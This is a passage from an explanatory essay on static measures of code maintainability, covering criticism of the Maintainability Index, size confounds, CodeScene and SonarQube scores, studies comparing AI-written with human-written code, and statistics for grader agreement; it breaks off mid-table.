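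The maintainability index has long been criticized. Van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"*, traces it to a set of Hewlett-Packard systems from the late 1980s, written in C and Pascal and between 1,000 and 10,000 lines long. Engineers rated each system's maintainability from 1 to 100. Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister then calculated 40 measures for each system and used regression to find the combination that best matched the ratings. The coefficients were therefore fitted to a few small programs, and toolmakers have kept them for very different languages without refitting them. Van Deursen also points out that the researchers reported no test of statistical significance.

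Van Deursen also objects that the original index averages the complexity and length of a system's parts, which hides the few parts that usually contain most of the complexity. The thresholds are questionable too. A 1994 paper set the boundaries between low, moderate and high maintainability at 65 and 85 on the original scale. Microsoft chose 10 and 20 on the new scale, to flag only code that was very likely to have a problem. The example code would fall in the low band on the original scale, at 58.2, and in Microsoft's green band on the new one, at 34.0, although the comparison is rough because the 1994 index also counted comments.

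A developer who replied to Van Deursen's post defended the index, saying they had used it for years on systems of up to 750,000 lines and found it helpful for deciding which of two functions to improve first. That is a more modest use than judging whether a repository is good, and it doesn't depend on the thresholds. The index may also be an unreliable guide to how well AI systems cope with code. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites work by Ramirez and Ekler in which the correlation between the index and agents' success at resolving problems reported in existing projects varied by language model.

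### Why size confounds structural measures

Van Deursen mainly objects that volume, complexity and lines of code all rise with size, so a developer might as well count lines. He cites a study in which four companies independently built the same application. The researchers concluded that people underrate size as a measure of maintainability and overrate more sophisticated ones. Campbell similarly argues that for a whole application, cyclomatic complexity correlates with lines of code and so adds no information.

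Differences in program length make it difficult to compare AI and human code by structural totals. A longer program tends to have more branches, duplicated lines and warnings, whoever wrote it. If coding agents write longer solutions than people do, most structural totals will make the agents' code look worse, and a researcher can't tell from the totals alone whether that code is more tangled or just longer.

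Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the totals by size, which lets them compare a project of 20,000 lines with one of 200,000. But, as with the Pylint score, this favours longer code. Versions A and B both have 40 decision points, which is 0.33 per statement in Version A and 0.13 in the longer Version B. Dividing by the number of functions also favours Version B, because it has more functions. If Version B's extra statements serve no purpose, the extra length is a defect that dividing by length hides.

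Dividing by size also works only if a measure rises in proportion to size, and some don't. A five-line program can't contain a duplicate by SonarQube's definition, so comparing duplication per line in very short programs and full repositories would unfairly favor the short programs. The comparison is cleanest when both authors are given the same task, because the totals are then meaningful without dividing by size, and researchers can report them next to the ratios.

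### CodeHealth and the technical-debt ratio

Newer composite measures are based on specific problems in the code. CodeHealth, from the software-analysis company CodeScene, scores each file from 1 to 10. According to *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), the score combines the number and severity of code smells, such as deeply nested logic and oversized classes, and covers 25 kinds of smell for Python. A score of 9 or more counts as healthy and a score below 4 as an alert.

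CodeScene weights the project score by lines of code. In an example in CodeScene's *Code Health*, the plain average of the file scores is 7.33 and the weighted average is 2.18. The plain average is higher because it counts tiny, simple files as much as a big one. *Technical Debt Friction for Maintenance Prioritization* (2026) describes a separate average that CodeScene reports for hotspots, the small group of files that developers change most often. This average is useful because a messy file that nobody edits causes little trouble.

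The same paper cites earlier research that linked lower CodeHealth to more defects and longer development times, and *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* reports that CodeHealth matched human ratings better than competing measures. Researchers connected with CodeScene did much of this work. Some features of the score complicate comparisons. Teams can change the rules in a settings file, as they can with Pylint. The factors listed in CodeScene's *How is Code Health Calculated?* also include two about people: several developers working on the same code at once, and complex code whose author has left. Both are maintenance risks, but they aren't properties of the code itself, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

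SonarQube's technical-debt ratio puts problems in terms of time. Each rule has an estimated repair time, so four violations that take ten minutes each add 40 minutes of "technical debt". SonarQube then divides the total by an estimate of what the code cost to write:

debt ratio = repair minutes / (30 × lines of code).

In Sonar's example, a project has 63,987 lines and 122,563 minutes of debt, so the ratio is 6.4%. By default, a ratio of up to 5% gets an A, 5% to 10% a B, and 50% or more an E.

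The 30 minutes per line is a default value. When a user asked on Sonar's forum where it came from, in *Where does the 0.06 days development cost come from*, the reply was that the origin was "a little bit lost in the mists of time" and that the value was supposed to include work such as testing. The figure is especially doubtful for AI-written code, which may take far less time to produce. If an administrator changed it to 3 minutes, the ratio in Sonar's example would become 64% and the grade would drop from B to E, although the code would be the same.

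The ratio also depends on the program's length. Suppose that each of the 30 messages in the booking program takes ten minutes to fix and that every statement takes one line. Version A would have a ratio of 8.3% and a rating of B, while Version B would have a ratio of 3.3% and a rating of A.

### Ten projects generated with Cursor

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Kashif, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied CodeScene and SonarQube to entire AI-written projects. One of the researchers used Cursor to build ten programs, including an online shop, a learning platform and a social media app, without writing any code by hand. Cursor first drew up the requirements and a list of features, which the researchers corrected. It then built one feature at a time, and the researcher tested each and reported faults before moving on to the next.

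The projects averaged 16,965 lines and 114 files. The researchers ran each program and checked it against its requirements, and on average it met 91% of them. Of the 16 failures, 11 were missing features and 5 were logical errors. The structural counts varied widely. The smallest project, a plugin for the website software WordPress, had 318 lines per file, and the learning platform had 119. These figures can't show which project is better structured, because a plugin and a platform with separate server and browser programs need different layouts.

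CodeScene reported 1,305 design issues and SonarQube 3,193. The SonarQube figure excludes 1,612 reports, a third of the original total, that the researchers rejected as false positives. For example, SonarQube flagged underscores in the plugin's class names, though the WordPress guidelines recommend them.

The most common CodeScene issues were duplicated code (383), complex functions (377) and long functions (171). In a vocabulary app, the six functions that generated easy, medium and hard quizzes contained about 150 duplicated lines and only 30 unique ones, so a developer would have to fix the same bug in three places. SonarQube's largest group of issues, with 1,128, covered code that didn't follow recommended practices for particular technologies. Nearly half of these broke the same rule, which requires developers using React, a library for building web pages, to declare what data each component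 expects. SonarQube also found 194 accessibility problems, such as form labels with no link to their input fields, a category missing from CodeScene's list.

SonarQube and CodeScene had only 133 issues in common. Of these, 82 were functions that SonarQube flagged for high cognitive complexity and CodeScene also flagged as complex. CodeScene, which uses cyclomatic complexity for this check, flagged 377 functions in all. Of the 171 functions that CodeScene flagged as too long, SonarQube flagged only 3. Kashif and colleagues attribute this to SonarQube's 150-line limit and to SonarQube being less likely to check the length of functions in browser code.

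They recommend prioritizing issues that both tools report. This is sensible for a team with limited time, but the agreement isn't strong confirmation. Both tools count branches in some form, so a function with very many branches will usually trigger both, even if developers don't find it hard to work with.

The choice of tool and the adjustment for size can both change which project looks worst.

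| Project | Lines | CodeScene issues | Per 1,000 lines | SonarQube issues | Per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV builder | 26,798 | 217 | 8.1 | 231 | 8.6 |
| Blog website | 15,071 | 116 | 7.7 | 584 | 38.7 |
| Social media app | 12,545 | 168 | 13.4 | 572 | 45.6 |

The CV builder has the most CodeScene issues of the ten projects, but the social media app has the most per thousand lines. SonarQube finds two and a half times as many issues in the blog website as in the CV builder, though the blog website has only a little over half as much code. This may be partly because the CV builder contains TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which developers declare data types anyway, so the React rule would have less to report.

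Kashif and colleagues had no human-written versions of the same programs, so they can't establish whether these numbers are high. Research on short programs may not apply to repositories, since CodeScene found no significant issues in their pilot with programs of under 1,000 lines.

### Fifty mature projects in 2021, 2024 and 2026

Results differ for established repositories. In October 2026 Marchezan and colleagues published measurements of the 2021, 2024 and 2026 versions of 50 open-source projects, 25 in Java and 25 in Python. The 2021 versions predate ChatGPT, developers may have used AI models on the 2024 versions, and all the projects had traces of coding agents by 2026. Each project began before 2021 and had at least 1,000 commits and two core authors, so the results apply to mature, collaborative projects and provide little evidence about programs that one person generates from scratch.

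The researchers calculated how fast each project grew per year. These are the medians.

| Yearly growth | Java, 2021–2024 | Java, 2024–2026 | Python, 2021–2024 | Python, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 7.3% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Functions | 8.8% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 7.7% |
| Classes | 7.2% | 7.3% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Files | 6.9% | 4.4% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Statements | 8.7% | 7.5% | 8.8% | 6.4% |

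Most of the medians for growth in these projects fell after 2024, even though agents can produce code very quickly. The largest drops were in the growth of files. But projects varied a great deal, and none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the data are consistent with no change in growth.

Marchezan and colleagues measured quality with SonarQube and divided most measures by the number of functions. Between 2021 and 2026, code smells per function fell by 7.3% and repair time per function by 11.0%, and both changes were significant in their main statistical model. A second, simpler test confirmed only the fall in code smells. Cyclomatic complexity per function barely changed, with the median going from 1.84 to 1.93 in Java and from 2.02 to 2.00 in Python.

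The choice of divisor could have affected the result. In Java, functions had higher median growth than lines in both periods, so smells per function could fall even if smells per line stayed the same. In Python, lines grew faster than functions, so smells per function could rise instead. The researchers found no significant difference between the two languages, so the divisor probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

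It's much less clear that AI caused the improvement. The study has no comparison group of similar projects that avoided agents, and the projects may have become tidier for other reasons, such as routine clean-up. Traces of an agent also don't show how much of the code it wrote. The results are good evidence against a general collapse in the structure of mature projects that use agents, but a modest harmful effect could still exist if other changes offset it. A study by He and colleagues, which had a comparison group, found that complexity rose after projects adopted Cursor.

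### Readability changes that lowered the Maintainability Index

In *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) looked for commits by coding agents that were meant to make code easier to read. They searched about 1.4 million commit messages for words such as "readability" and "clarity" and found 4,115 matches (0.3%). They used Radon to measure the code before and after 403 of these commits that changed Python files.

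The Maintainability Index fell in 56.1% of the commits. Cyclomatic complexity rose in 42.7% and fell in only 9.7%, and the number of lines rose in 71.5%. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that such commits often make the code's structure worse, and suggest that toolmakers add agents that check these measures and reject changes that make the code harder to read.

The typical change is small enough to give reason for doubt. The median fall in the index was 0.12 points on a 100-point scale, and adding one line to a 100-line file lowers the index by 0.09 points through the added length alone. Few developers would notice such a difference, and many ways of making code clearer, such as naming an intermediate result, add lines.

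Even a standard improvement to code can lower the index. Suppose a developer splits the one long function in the earlier example (V = 1,000, G = 10, L = 100) into four with clear names, which adds six lines. Total complexity rises from 10 to 13, because each of the three extra functions adds 1. Even if the volume doesn't change, the index falls from 34.0 to 33.1, about eight times the median fall in the study. An agent that rejected changes because they lowered the index would block this split.

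Some of the commits may still have made the code worse. The mean fall was 3.25 points, far more than the median, so a minority of commits must have had large drops. The researchers also read a sample of 231 commits and judged that 42.4% addressed complex or overlong logic. If so many commits were meant to simplify logic, one might expect complexity to fall in more than 9.7% of cases. This is weak evidence that agents often fail to simplify code when they try, since clearer logic can have just as many branches.

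An agent may also add a feature in the same commit as a readability change, and the feature would raise both length and complexity. The researchers compared the aims of the agents' commits with those of human ones, but they didn't measure human readability commits in the same way, so people's changes might lower the index just as often. For the median commit, the index is probably at fault. For commits with large drops, someone would have to read the changes to find out whether the agent made the code more tangled or simply added something new.

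## AI-written and human-written code compared by static analysis

Kashif and colleagues had no human code to compare with their ten Cursor projects. Other studies compare AI-written code with human-written code, but their results conflict. Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and found both improvements and risks in correctness, security, maintainability and complexity. Much of the conflict comes from choices researchers make before they run any tool, such as whose code represents "human" code, which rules count, and whether to count messages per function or per line.

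### Half a million functions, each written four times

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares 507,044 human-written functions from about 17,000 GitHub repositories, 285,249 in Python and 221,795 in Java, with versions written by ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 model of April 2023), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. Each model received every function's docstring and opening line, which gives the function's name and inputs, and had to write the rest. All three models date from before 2025, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

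The researchers ran Pylint on the Python code and PMD on the Java code, and used Semgrep to look for security weaknesses in both. They dropped the rules on style and documentation, which left 350 of Pylint's 417 rules and 226 of PMD's 290. They also ignored failed imports, because a function taken out of its project is separated from the packages it needs.

Pylint and PMD have different rules, so comparing their messages requires a common set of categories. Cotroneo and colleagues used Orthogonal Defect Classification, a scheme from 1992 that sorts defects by their nature. Two of them independently assigned every rule to a category, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

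| Defect type | Pylint rules | PMD rules | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | 46 | 13 | The code uses a variable before giving it a value |
| Algorithm | 118 | 88 | A function has too many branches |
| Interface | 113 | 12 | A call leaves out a required input |
| Checking | 23 | 26 | An error handler is empty |
| Timing | 1 | 11 | A lock meant to keep tasks apart has no effect |
| Function, class or object | 49 | 76 | A local name hides a global one |

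"Defect" here covers much more than bugs. PMD has a rule against high cyclomatic complexity, and the study classed violations under Algorithm because the remedy is to restructure the logic. Human-written Java functions were longer and had more branches, and the complexity warning was their most common, with 15,435 cases. Many of those functions may have worked correctly. The number of defects in each category also depends on what each tool checks. Pylint has only one timing rule, so a near-absence of timing defects in Python doesn't show that the code handles simultaneous tasks well.

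These are the shares of functions with at least one message.

| Version | Python, defects | Java, defects | Python, security | Java, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 55.5% | 34.3% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT | 38.7% | 35.3% | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.0% | 69.9% | 8.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.5% | 27.2% | 5.7% | 6.1% |

Neither AI nor people did consistently better on defects. Qwen had the highest share of defective code in Python and the lowest in Java. On security, every model did worse than the human authors in both languages. In Python, Semgrep reported 13,419 places in ChatGPT's code where an attacker might be able to inject an operating system command, compared with 2,243 in the human code. DeepSeek's Java code had 30,031 cases of writing sensitive information to log files, compared with 3,736 in the human code.

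One Pylint warning accounts for nearly half of the defects in human Python code (202,259 of 429,247). Python programmers start a name with an underscore to mark it as internal to a class, and Pylint issues this warning when outside code uses such a name. Cotroneo and colleagues point out that developers often do this on purpose. The experiment may also have inflated the number. Many Python functions belong to a class and may use its internal names freely, but Pylint can't detect this when it analyzes the function alone.

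The most typical AI defect, the unused parameter, has a similar problem. Qwen's Python code had 213,264 of them. The prompt fixed the parameter list, so whenever a model wrote a simpler function than the original, some parameters were likely to go unused. In ordinary work, a developer or coding agent could remove them.

### The 2026 extension to C and a newer model

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) expanded the dataset to 787,562 functions by adding 280,518 in C. The defect and security counts for Python and Java are the same as in 2025 because the code is the same, so they don't independently confirm the earlier study. The paper also recalculated function sizes, which raised the average length of Qwen's Python functions from 4.5 lines to 7.2. AI functions were still shorter, at about half the length of human ones in all three languages.

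For C, the team used the linter Clang-Tidy and replaced ChatGPT with gpt-oss-20B, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The share of functions with a defect varied much less than in Java. It was 42.4% for gpt-oss, 45.9% for people, 46.0% for Qwen and 49.3% for DeepSeek.

The security results for C seem to reverse those from 2025. Semgrep gave its higher severity ratings to 13,565 findings in human code, 11,491 in DeepSeek's, 6,580 in Qwen's and 5,941 in gpt-oss's. The findings in human code were mostly buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data.

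But the human C functions were also the longest, at 26.4 lines on average. Per 1,000 lines, human code had about 1.8 severe findings, compared with 1.9 for Qwen, 1.5 for gpt-oss and 5.8 for DeepSeek, so only gpt-oss did better than the human authors. Qwen's raw count is also artificially low because 16% of its C functions were empty or unreadable to the tools, and Semgrep couldn't find weaknesses in them.

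Improta and colleagues suspect that the AI functions are short because they leave out error handling and unusual cases. This is plausible, because a docstring of a few dozen words rarely mentions everything the original function had to deal with. But the researchers had no tests for the functions, so they couldn't check whether either version did what its docstring described.

Claude Opus 4.8, a more recent model released in May 2026, was also tested on 600 functions, 200 in each language. These came from a collection of 27,346 difficult cases. A function was included if the versions written by at least two older models each produced three or more static analysis messages and had at least one type of problem in common.

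| 600 difficult functions | Human | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Total defects | 947 | 933 |
| Python functions with a security finding | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Java functions with a security finding | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| C functions with a security finding | 40.0% | 46.5% |

Claude's functions were 99% as long as the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C, so the extreme brevity of the older AI code seems to be a trait of those older models. The difference in defects also nearly disappeared. The security gap is clear only in Python. The difference in Java could easily be due to chance, and the one in C is borderline.

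Severe security findings were also more common in Claude's Python code, at 7.5% of functions against 1.5%, but the counts are small (15 functions against 3). The researchers chose these cases because older models had trouble with them, so the percentages don't describe typical code, and comparing Claude with those models would be unfair to them.

### How the denominator changes the winner

In the C data, gpt-oss code had fewer defects per function than human-written code but more per line. The human-written code had 224,585 defects in 280,518 functions, or 0.80 per function, while the gpt-oss code had 190,828, or 0.68. The gpt-oss functions averaged 14.5 lines and the human-written ones 26.4, so there were about 47 defects per 1,000 lines in the gpt-oss code and 30 in the human-written code.

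In Python, whether AI-written or human-written code does better can also depend on a single rule. The table applies the same calculation to the published totals, with and without Pylint's message about underscored names. The figures are approximate because the average lengths leave out functions that the tools couldn't read.

| Code | Defects per function | Defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
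| C, human | 0.80 | 30 |
| C, gpt-oss-20B | 0.68 | 47 |
| Python, all retained rules, human | 1.50 | 118 |
| Python, all retained rules, ChatGPT | 0.65 | 95 |
| Python, without the underscore rule, human | 0.80 | 62 |
| Python, without the underscore rule, ChatGPT | 0.62 | 92 |

With all the retained rules, ChatGPT wins on both measures. Without the underscore rule, it still wins per function but loses clearly per line.

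Whether it is fairer to count linter messages per function or per line depends on whether the shorter function does the whole job. If gpt-oss did everything the human function did in half the lines, the count per function is the right one. If it skipped half the necessary checks, the omission improves its score per function. Counting per line doesn't fully solve that problem, because linters don't add a message for each missing feature.

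Length also explains most of the link between complexity and defects. In human Java code, the rank correlation between cyclomatic complexity and the number of defects fell from about 0.49 to 0.13 once Improta and colleagues controlled for length. The correlation between the Maintainability Index and defects went from −0.51 to −0.01. This supports Van Deursen's complaint that such measures mostly reflect size. The AI functions scored 7 to 10 points higher on the Maintainability Index on average, but that is therefore poor evidence of better engineering.

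### Seventy-three models on the same kind of puzzle

A study with tests can at least exclude programs that don't work. *Beyond Functional Correctness: Static Code Quality Profiling of LLM-Generated Code* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) analysed 65,663 short Python programs by 73 AI models. (The study of Cursor projects has the same main title.) The programs were answers to LiveCodeBench, a set of up to 1,055 programming puzzles graded easy, medium or hard. The study included no human code, so it compares the models only with each other.

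Huang and colleagues found that models with similar test pass rates could still have very different static analysis results. The averages below are for four models from 2025 and include only programs that passed the tests on hard puzzles. Line counts exclude comments and blank lines.

| Model | Lines | Pylint messages | Pylint messages per 100 lines | SonarQube maintainability issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
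| o3 (OpenAI) | 35.9 | 9.7 | 27.0 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 27.3 | 12.4 | 45.3 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 42.1 | 13.4 | 31.8 | 1.9 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B (Nvidia) | 46.7 | 59.4 | 127.3 | 2.2 |

Claude Opus 4's code had fewer Pylint messages per program than DeepSeek-R1's but more per line. It also had more Pylint messages than o3's but less than half as many SonarQube issues. Most of Claude's Pylint messages, 10.6 of 12.4, were about coding conventions, which Cotroneo and colleagues would largely have excluded. A ranking of these models would therefore depend on the rules applied and on whether messages are counted per program or per line.

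Nemotron's warning count is high even relative to the length of its code. It had 94.5 Pylint warnings per 100 lines, while none of the other nine models in the published comparison had more than 7.1 on hard puzzles. Nearly one warning per line looks more like the same problem repeated than dozens of separate faults. An unusual indentation style would have this effect, as it did in DeepMind's repositories.

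Harder puzzles led to more Pylint messages, mainly because they needed more code. Working programs from Qwen3-235B, a newer relative of the Qwen model above, had 5.2 messages on easy puzzles and 13.9 on hard ones, but the number per 100 lines fell from 45.7 to 33.8. It fell partly because some messages, such as the one for a missing file docstring, appear only once per file, however long the file is.

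If a comparison includes only working programs, some of the differences between models may come from differences in the puzzles they solved. A stronger model solves more of the difficult puzzles, so its working programs include solutions to puzzles that a weaker model failed.

The results also depend on the type of puzzle. On LiveCodeBench, greater accuracy went with longer and more complex code. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 29 of the models on HumanEval, an older set of small tasks, the more accurate models tended to have fewer messages. SonarQube found almost no security problems on LiveCodeBench, but such puzzles leave little room for them because they rarely involve passwords, databases or network connections.

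### Contest answers as the human baseline

*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about AI. It used SonarQube to compare Python solutions by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with human solutions to the same problems. The AI code had fewer bugs overall, and SonarQube estimated that its issues would take less time to fix. On competition problems, the hardest of three levels, the AI code sometimes had serious structural problems that the human code lacked.

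The human baseline probably helps explain the favourable result. The human solutions came from sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder, where people often write against the clock and nobody has to maintain the program afterwards. Cotroneo and colleagues used functions from popular GitHub repositories, which are more likely to have been reviewed and repaired. GPT-4o could therefore write tidier code than contest entrants without matching the developers of an established project.

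Some of the AI code may also draw heavily on human work. In one version of the experiment, GPT-4o's prompt included human solutions to the problem it had to solve. It passed the tests on its first attempt 86% of the time, but it had working answers to copy from. In another version, GPT-4o received further training on 240 problems and their solutions. Its code then had fewer of the most severe issues, but this wasn't much of an improvement because only 47% of its solutions passed. The human solutions had the highest pass rate.

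### AI-written code that developers kept

Developers usually reject bad suggestions, ask again and edit the result before AI-written code enters a real project. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched for such code using comments like "generated by ChatGPT". In hand-checked samples, they had correctly identified 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files.

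The study compared 36,855 AI-written pieces of code, mostly functions, and 7,471 files against human code from the same repositories. The human code, preferably from a nearby folder, had to be in the same language, close in length (within 20% where possible), and older than the repository's first known AI-assisted change.

Across 77 measures of size, structure, style and security, the structural differences were very small, even when statistically significant. Mao and colleagues suggest that developers adapt AI code until it fits its surroundings. The matching is another possible explanation. If every AI function is paired with a human function of similar length, the two groups will have similar lengths by design, and probably similar numbers of branches.

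The two results seem opposed but are compatible. Cotroneo and colleagues compared code written for the same task and let the length vary. Mao and colleagues compared code of similar length without matching the tasks, so their comparison would show almost no difference even if AI wrote much shorter functions than people for any given task.

The team also ran CodeQL, a static-analysis tool that looks for bugs and security weaknesses. It reported 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 for human code. Unused variables and code that can never run made up 44.6% of the AI alerts and 51.0% of the human ones, and they account for roughly two thirds of the gap. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost identical, at 0.514 and 0.52 per 1,000 lines. The human code is also older by the study's design, so it may have had more time to accumulate unused code from earlier edits.

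The high-risk results by language are nearly the reverse of those for generated functions. Mao and colleagues found higher rates for AI in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and lower rates in Java, Python and C++. In Cotroneo's data, AI did worse on security in Java and Python. The denominator can't explain this difference, because the AI functions in Java and Python were shorter, so dividing by lines would make them look even worse. The remaining possible explanations are differences in tools, differences in tasks and the developers' corrections, and these studies can't separate them.

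Two of the style results also need careful interpretation. AI files had a higher proportion of comments, but the researchers identified AI files through their comments, so the sample favours commented code. Human files had more duplicated lines (27.6% against 14.3%), mostly copies shared between files. This could be because the comparison used up to two human files for each AI file, often from the same part of the project, where files may resemble each other. However, the gap remained when the researchers kept only one human file per AI file, which makes this explanation less likely.

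The sample leaves out AI code that nobody labelled in a comment. ChatGPT was the tool named most often, so the results are more representative of code that people pasted in and credited than of code written by coding agents.

### From functions to whole repositories

Most of these comparisons can't establish the quality of a whole repository. Cotroneo, Improta and their colleagues examined functions in isolation, and had to switch off 12 PMD rules about classes because the Java functions had been separated from their original classes. The programs by GPT-4o and the 73 models are answers to separate puzzles. Mao and colleagues took their code from real repositories but still measured it in pieces.

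Da Mota and Gama (2026), in *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, measured complete applications. In May 2026 they gave the same description of a wildlife-reporting app for a nature park to Lovable, v0 and Replit, three services that build web applications from plain English. Each service built the app three times, and they analysed all nine projects with SonarQube. The table gives each service's totals across its three versions.

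| Service | Lines | SonarQube issues | Issues per 1,000 lines | Estimated repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable | 17,081 | 390 | 22.8 | 63 hours |
| v0 | 27,583 | 254 | 9.2 | 16 hours |
| Replit | 48,411 | 463 | 9.6 | 28 hours |

Replit had the most issues in total, but Lovable had more than twice as many per line. About 60% of Replit's lines were duplicates, compared with less than 7% in every v0 project. This duplication makes Replit's rate per line look better, and all nine apps were supposed to do the same job, so the totals should count at least as much as the rates.

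The results also varied between attempts. Lovable's three versions had 59, 167 and 164 issues from the same prompt, so a study with one project per tool could easily have ranked the services differently. Lovable's most common problem was outdated functions, with 204 cases. Da Mota and Gama suggest that models learn these from old code.

The park app had no human-built version for comparison. Marchezan and colleagues had older human-written versions of whole repositories but couldn't separate out the AI-written code. A direct comparison would need people and AI systems to build the same complete application, with tests to confirm that both versions work.

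## Expert grading and how consistent it is

Two developers who read Version B of the booking program may disagree about whether its nine files divide the work sensibly. Researchers use expert ratings to test automated measures, so inconsistent ratings make it harder to tell a good measure from a bad one.

### Grades, rubric scores, paired choices and merge decisions

In the simplest form of expert judgement, a reviewer reads Version B and gives it an overall grade, say 7 out of 10. The reviewer can take any fault into account, including ones nobody listed beforehand, but the grade doesn't show which faults lowered it. If one reviewer deducts three points for weak tests and another deducts three for confusing names, their grades match even though they disagree about what is wrong with the code.

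A rubric score consists of separate judgements on named criteria, so it shows where two reviewers differ and what the developer could improve. However, a serious fault may fall outside the criteria, and the total depends on the weight chosen for each criterion.

In a paired comparison, the reviewer sees two solutions and picks the better one. This removes the effect of differences in strictness, because a harsh reviewer and a lenient one can pick the same winner. But the winner may still be bad, or barely better than the loser. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, had people choose between two corrections for the same security weakness, and participants had to pick one even if they thought both were acceptable. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of work, since 20 repositories make 190 pairs.

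A merge decision is a maintainer's judgment of whether a change should enter the project now. It has real consequences, so the maintainer has a reason to get it right. But it is only a yes or no, and it depends on matters other than the code, such as whether the maintainers want the feature. Gao and colleagues found that many merged changes have no recorded review. Maintainers have rejected, on a second look, patches that their projects had already merged. Each decision also covers only one change, so it gives little information about the rest of the repository.

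### A rubric for a whole repository

This invented rubric describes three of five levels. A reviewer would use 2 and 4 for cases in between.

| Criterion | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A typical new feature requires edits in many unrelated files | Most features have an obvious place, but some logic exists in several copies | A typical new feature requires edits in one or two files |
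| Readability | The reviewer has to run the code to find out what it does | The reviewer can follow the main path but has to reread some functions | The reviewer can explain any function after one reading |
| Tests | There are no tests, or they pass even if the code is wrong | Tests cover ordinary use but few failures | Tests cover ordinary use and likely failures |
| Documentation | A newcomer can't install the program from the instructions | A newcomer can run the program but has to guess why it works as it does | A newcomer can run the program and find the reasons for its main design decisions |
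| Fit to the task | A required feature is missing or broken | All required features work, but there are unrequested additions | The program does what the task asked and nothing else |

The levels describe things a reviewer can try out. For example, a reviewer grading the design of the booking program could plan a new cancellation rule and count the files it would affect. With levels such as "poor", "average" and "good", reviewers would each have to invent their own standard.

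The five scores are more useful than their average. A repository that scores 1 for fit to the task and 5 on the other four measures averages 4.2, even though a required feature is missing or broken.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Suppose two graders judge the same 100 repositories and accept or reject each one.

| | Grader 2 accepts | Grader 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 accepts | 50 | 15 |
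| Grader 1 rejects | 15 | 20 |

They agree on 70 repositories, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.70. But each of them accepts 65 repositories, and two people who accepted 65% at random would often agree too. Both would accept a repository with probability 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225 and both would reject it with probability 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.545. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the graders achieved:

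κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.34.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here, 70% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about one third.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the judgements are the same. Suppose two graders review 100 repositories. Both accept 90, and each rejects a different five of the other ten. They agree 90% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.89. Both numbers are informative, because the graders nearly always agree but never reject the same repository, so there is no evidence that they can pick out the bad ones.

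Ordinary kappa also treats all disagreements as equal. This is fine for accept-or-reject decisions, but on a five-point scale a 4 and a 5 are much closer than a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa penalizes larger gaps more. With the common quadratic weights, the penalty is 1 for a one-point gap and 16 for a four-point gap. Krippendorff's alpha can use similar penalties, and it can handle more than two graders and missing grades.

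For numerical scores, researchers often use an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the repositories. If one grader always gives a point less than another, versions of the ICC that measure consistency ignore the gap, while versions that measure absolute agreement count it as error. Measuring consistency is enough for ranking repositories, but a fixed pass mark requires measuring absolute agreement.

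An ICC can also describe either a single grader or the average of a panel, and the two can be very different. If R is the reliability of one grader, the reliability of the average of k graders is

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

If a single grader's reliability (R) is 0.25, the average score from a panel of four has a reliability of 0.57, and the average from a panel of twelve has a reliability of 0.80. A study that reports 0.80 for a panel of twelve therefore doesn't show that any one grader is reliable.

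### Twenty-eight graders and an assignment marked twice

Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, tested a rubric that King's College London had used for years. They recruited 28 of the university's students, 20 at master's or PhD level and eight third-year undergraduates. All were proficient in Java, but most had never graded before, so the results apply to typical teaching assistants rather than senior developers.

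The graders marked small but complete projects in which first-year students had extended a simulation of foxes and rabbits with new species, day and night, and optional features such as weather or disease. The median project had 19 classes and 1,345 lines of code. The graders worked in seven groups of four, and everyone in a group marked the same 40 projects in two batches of 20. They graded each project separately for correctness, elegance (the quality of the design), readability and documentation, on a 14-step scale from F to A++.

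The second batch included one project from the first to check whether each grader would grade it consistently. The last column of the table shows how much grades changed on average between the two markings.

| Skill | Krippendorff's alpha, average | Gwet's AC2, average | Change at second marking, in steps |
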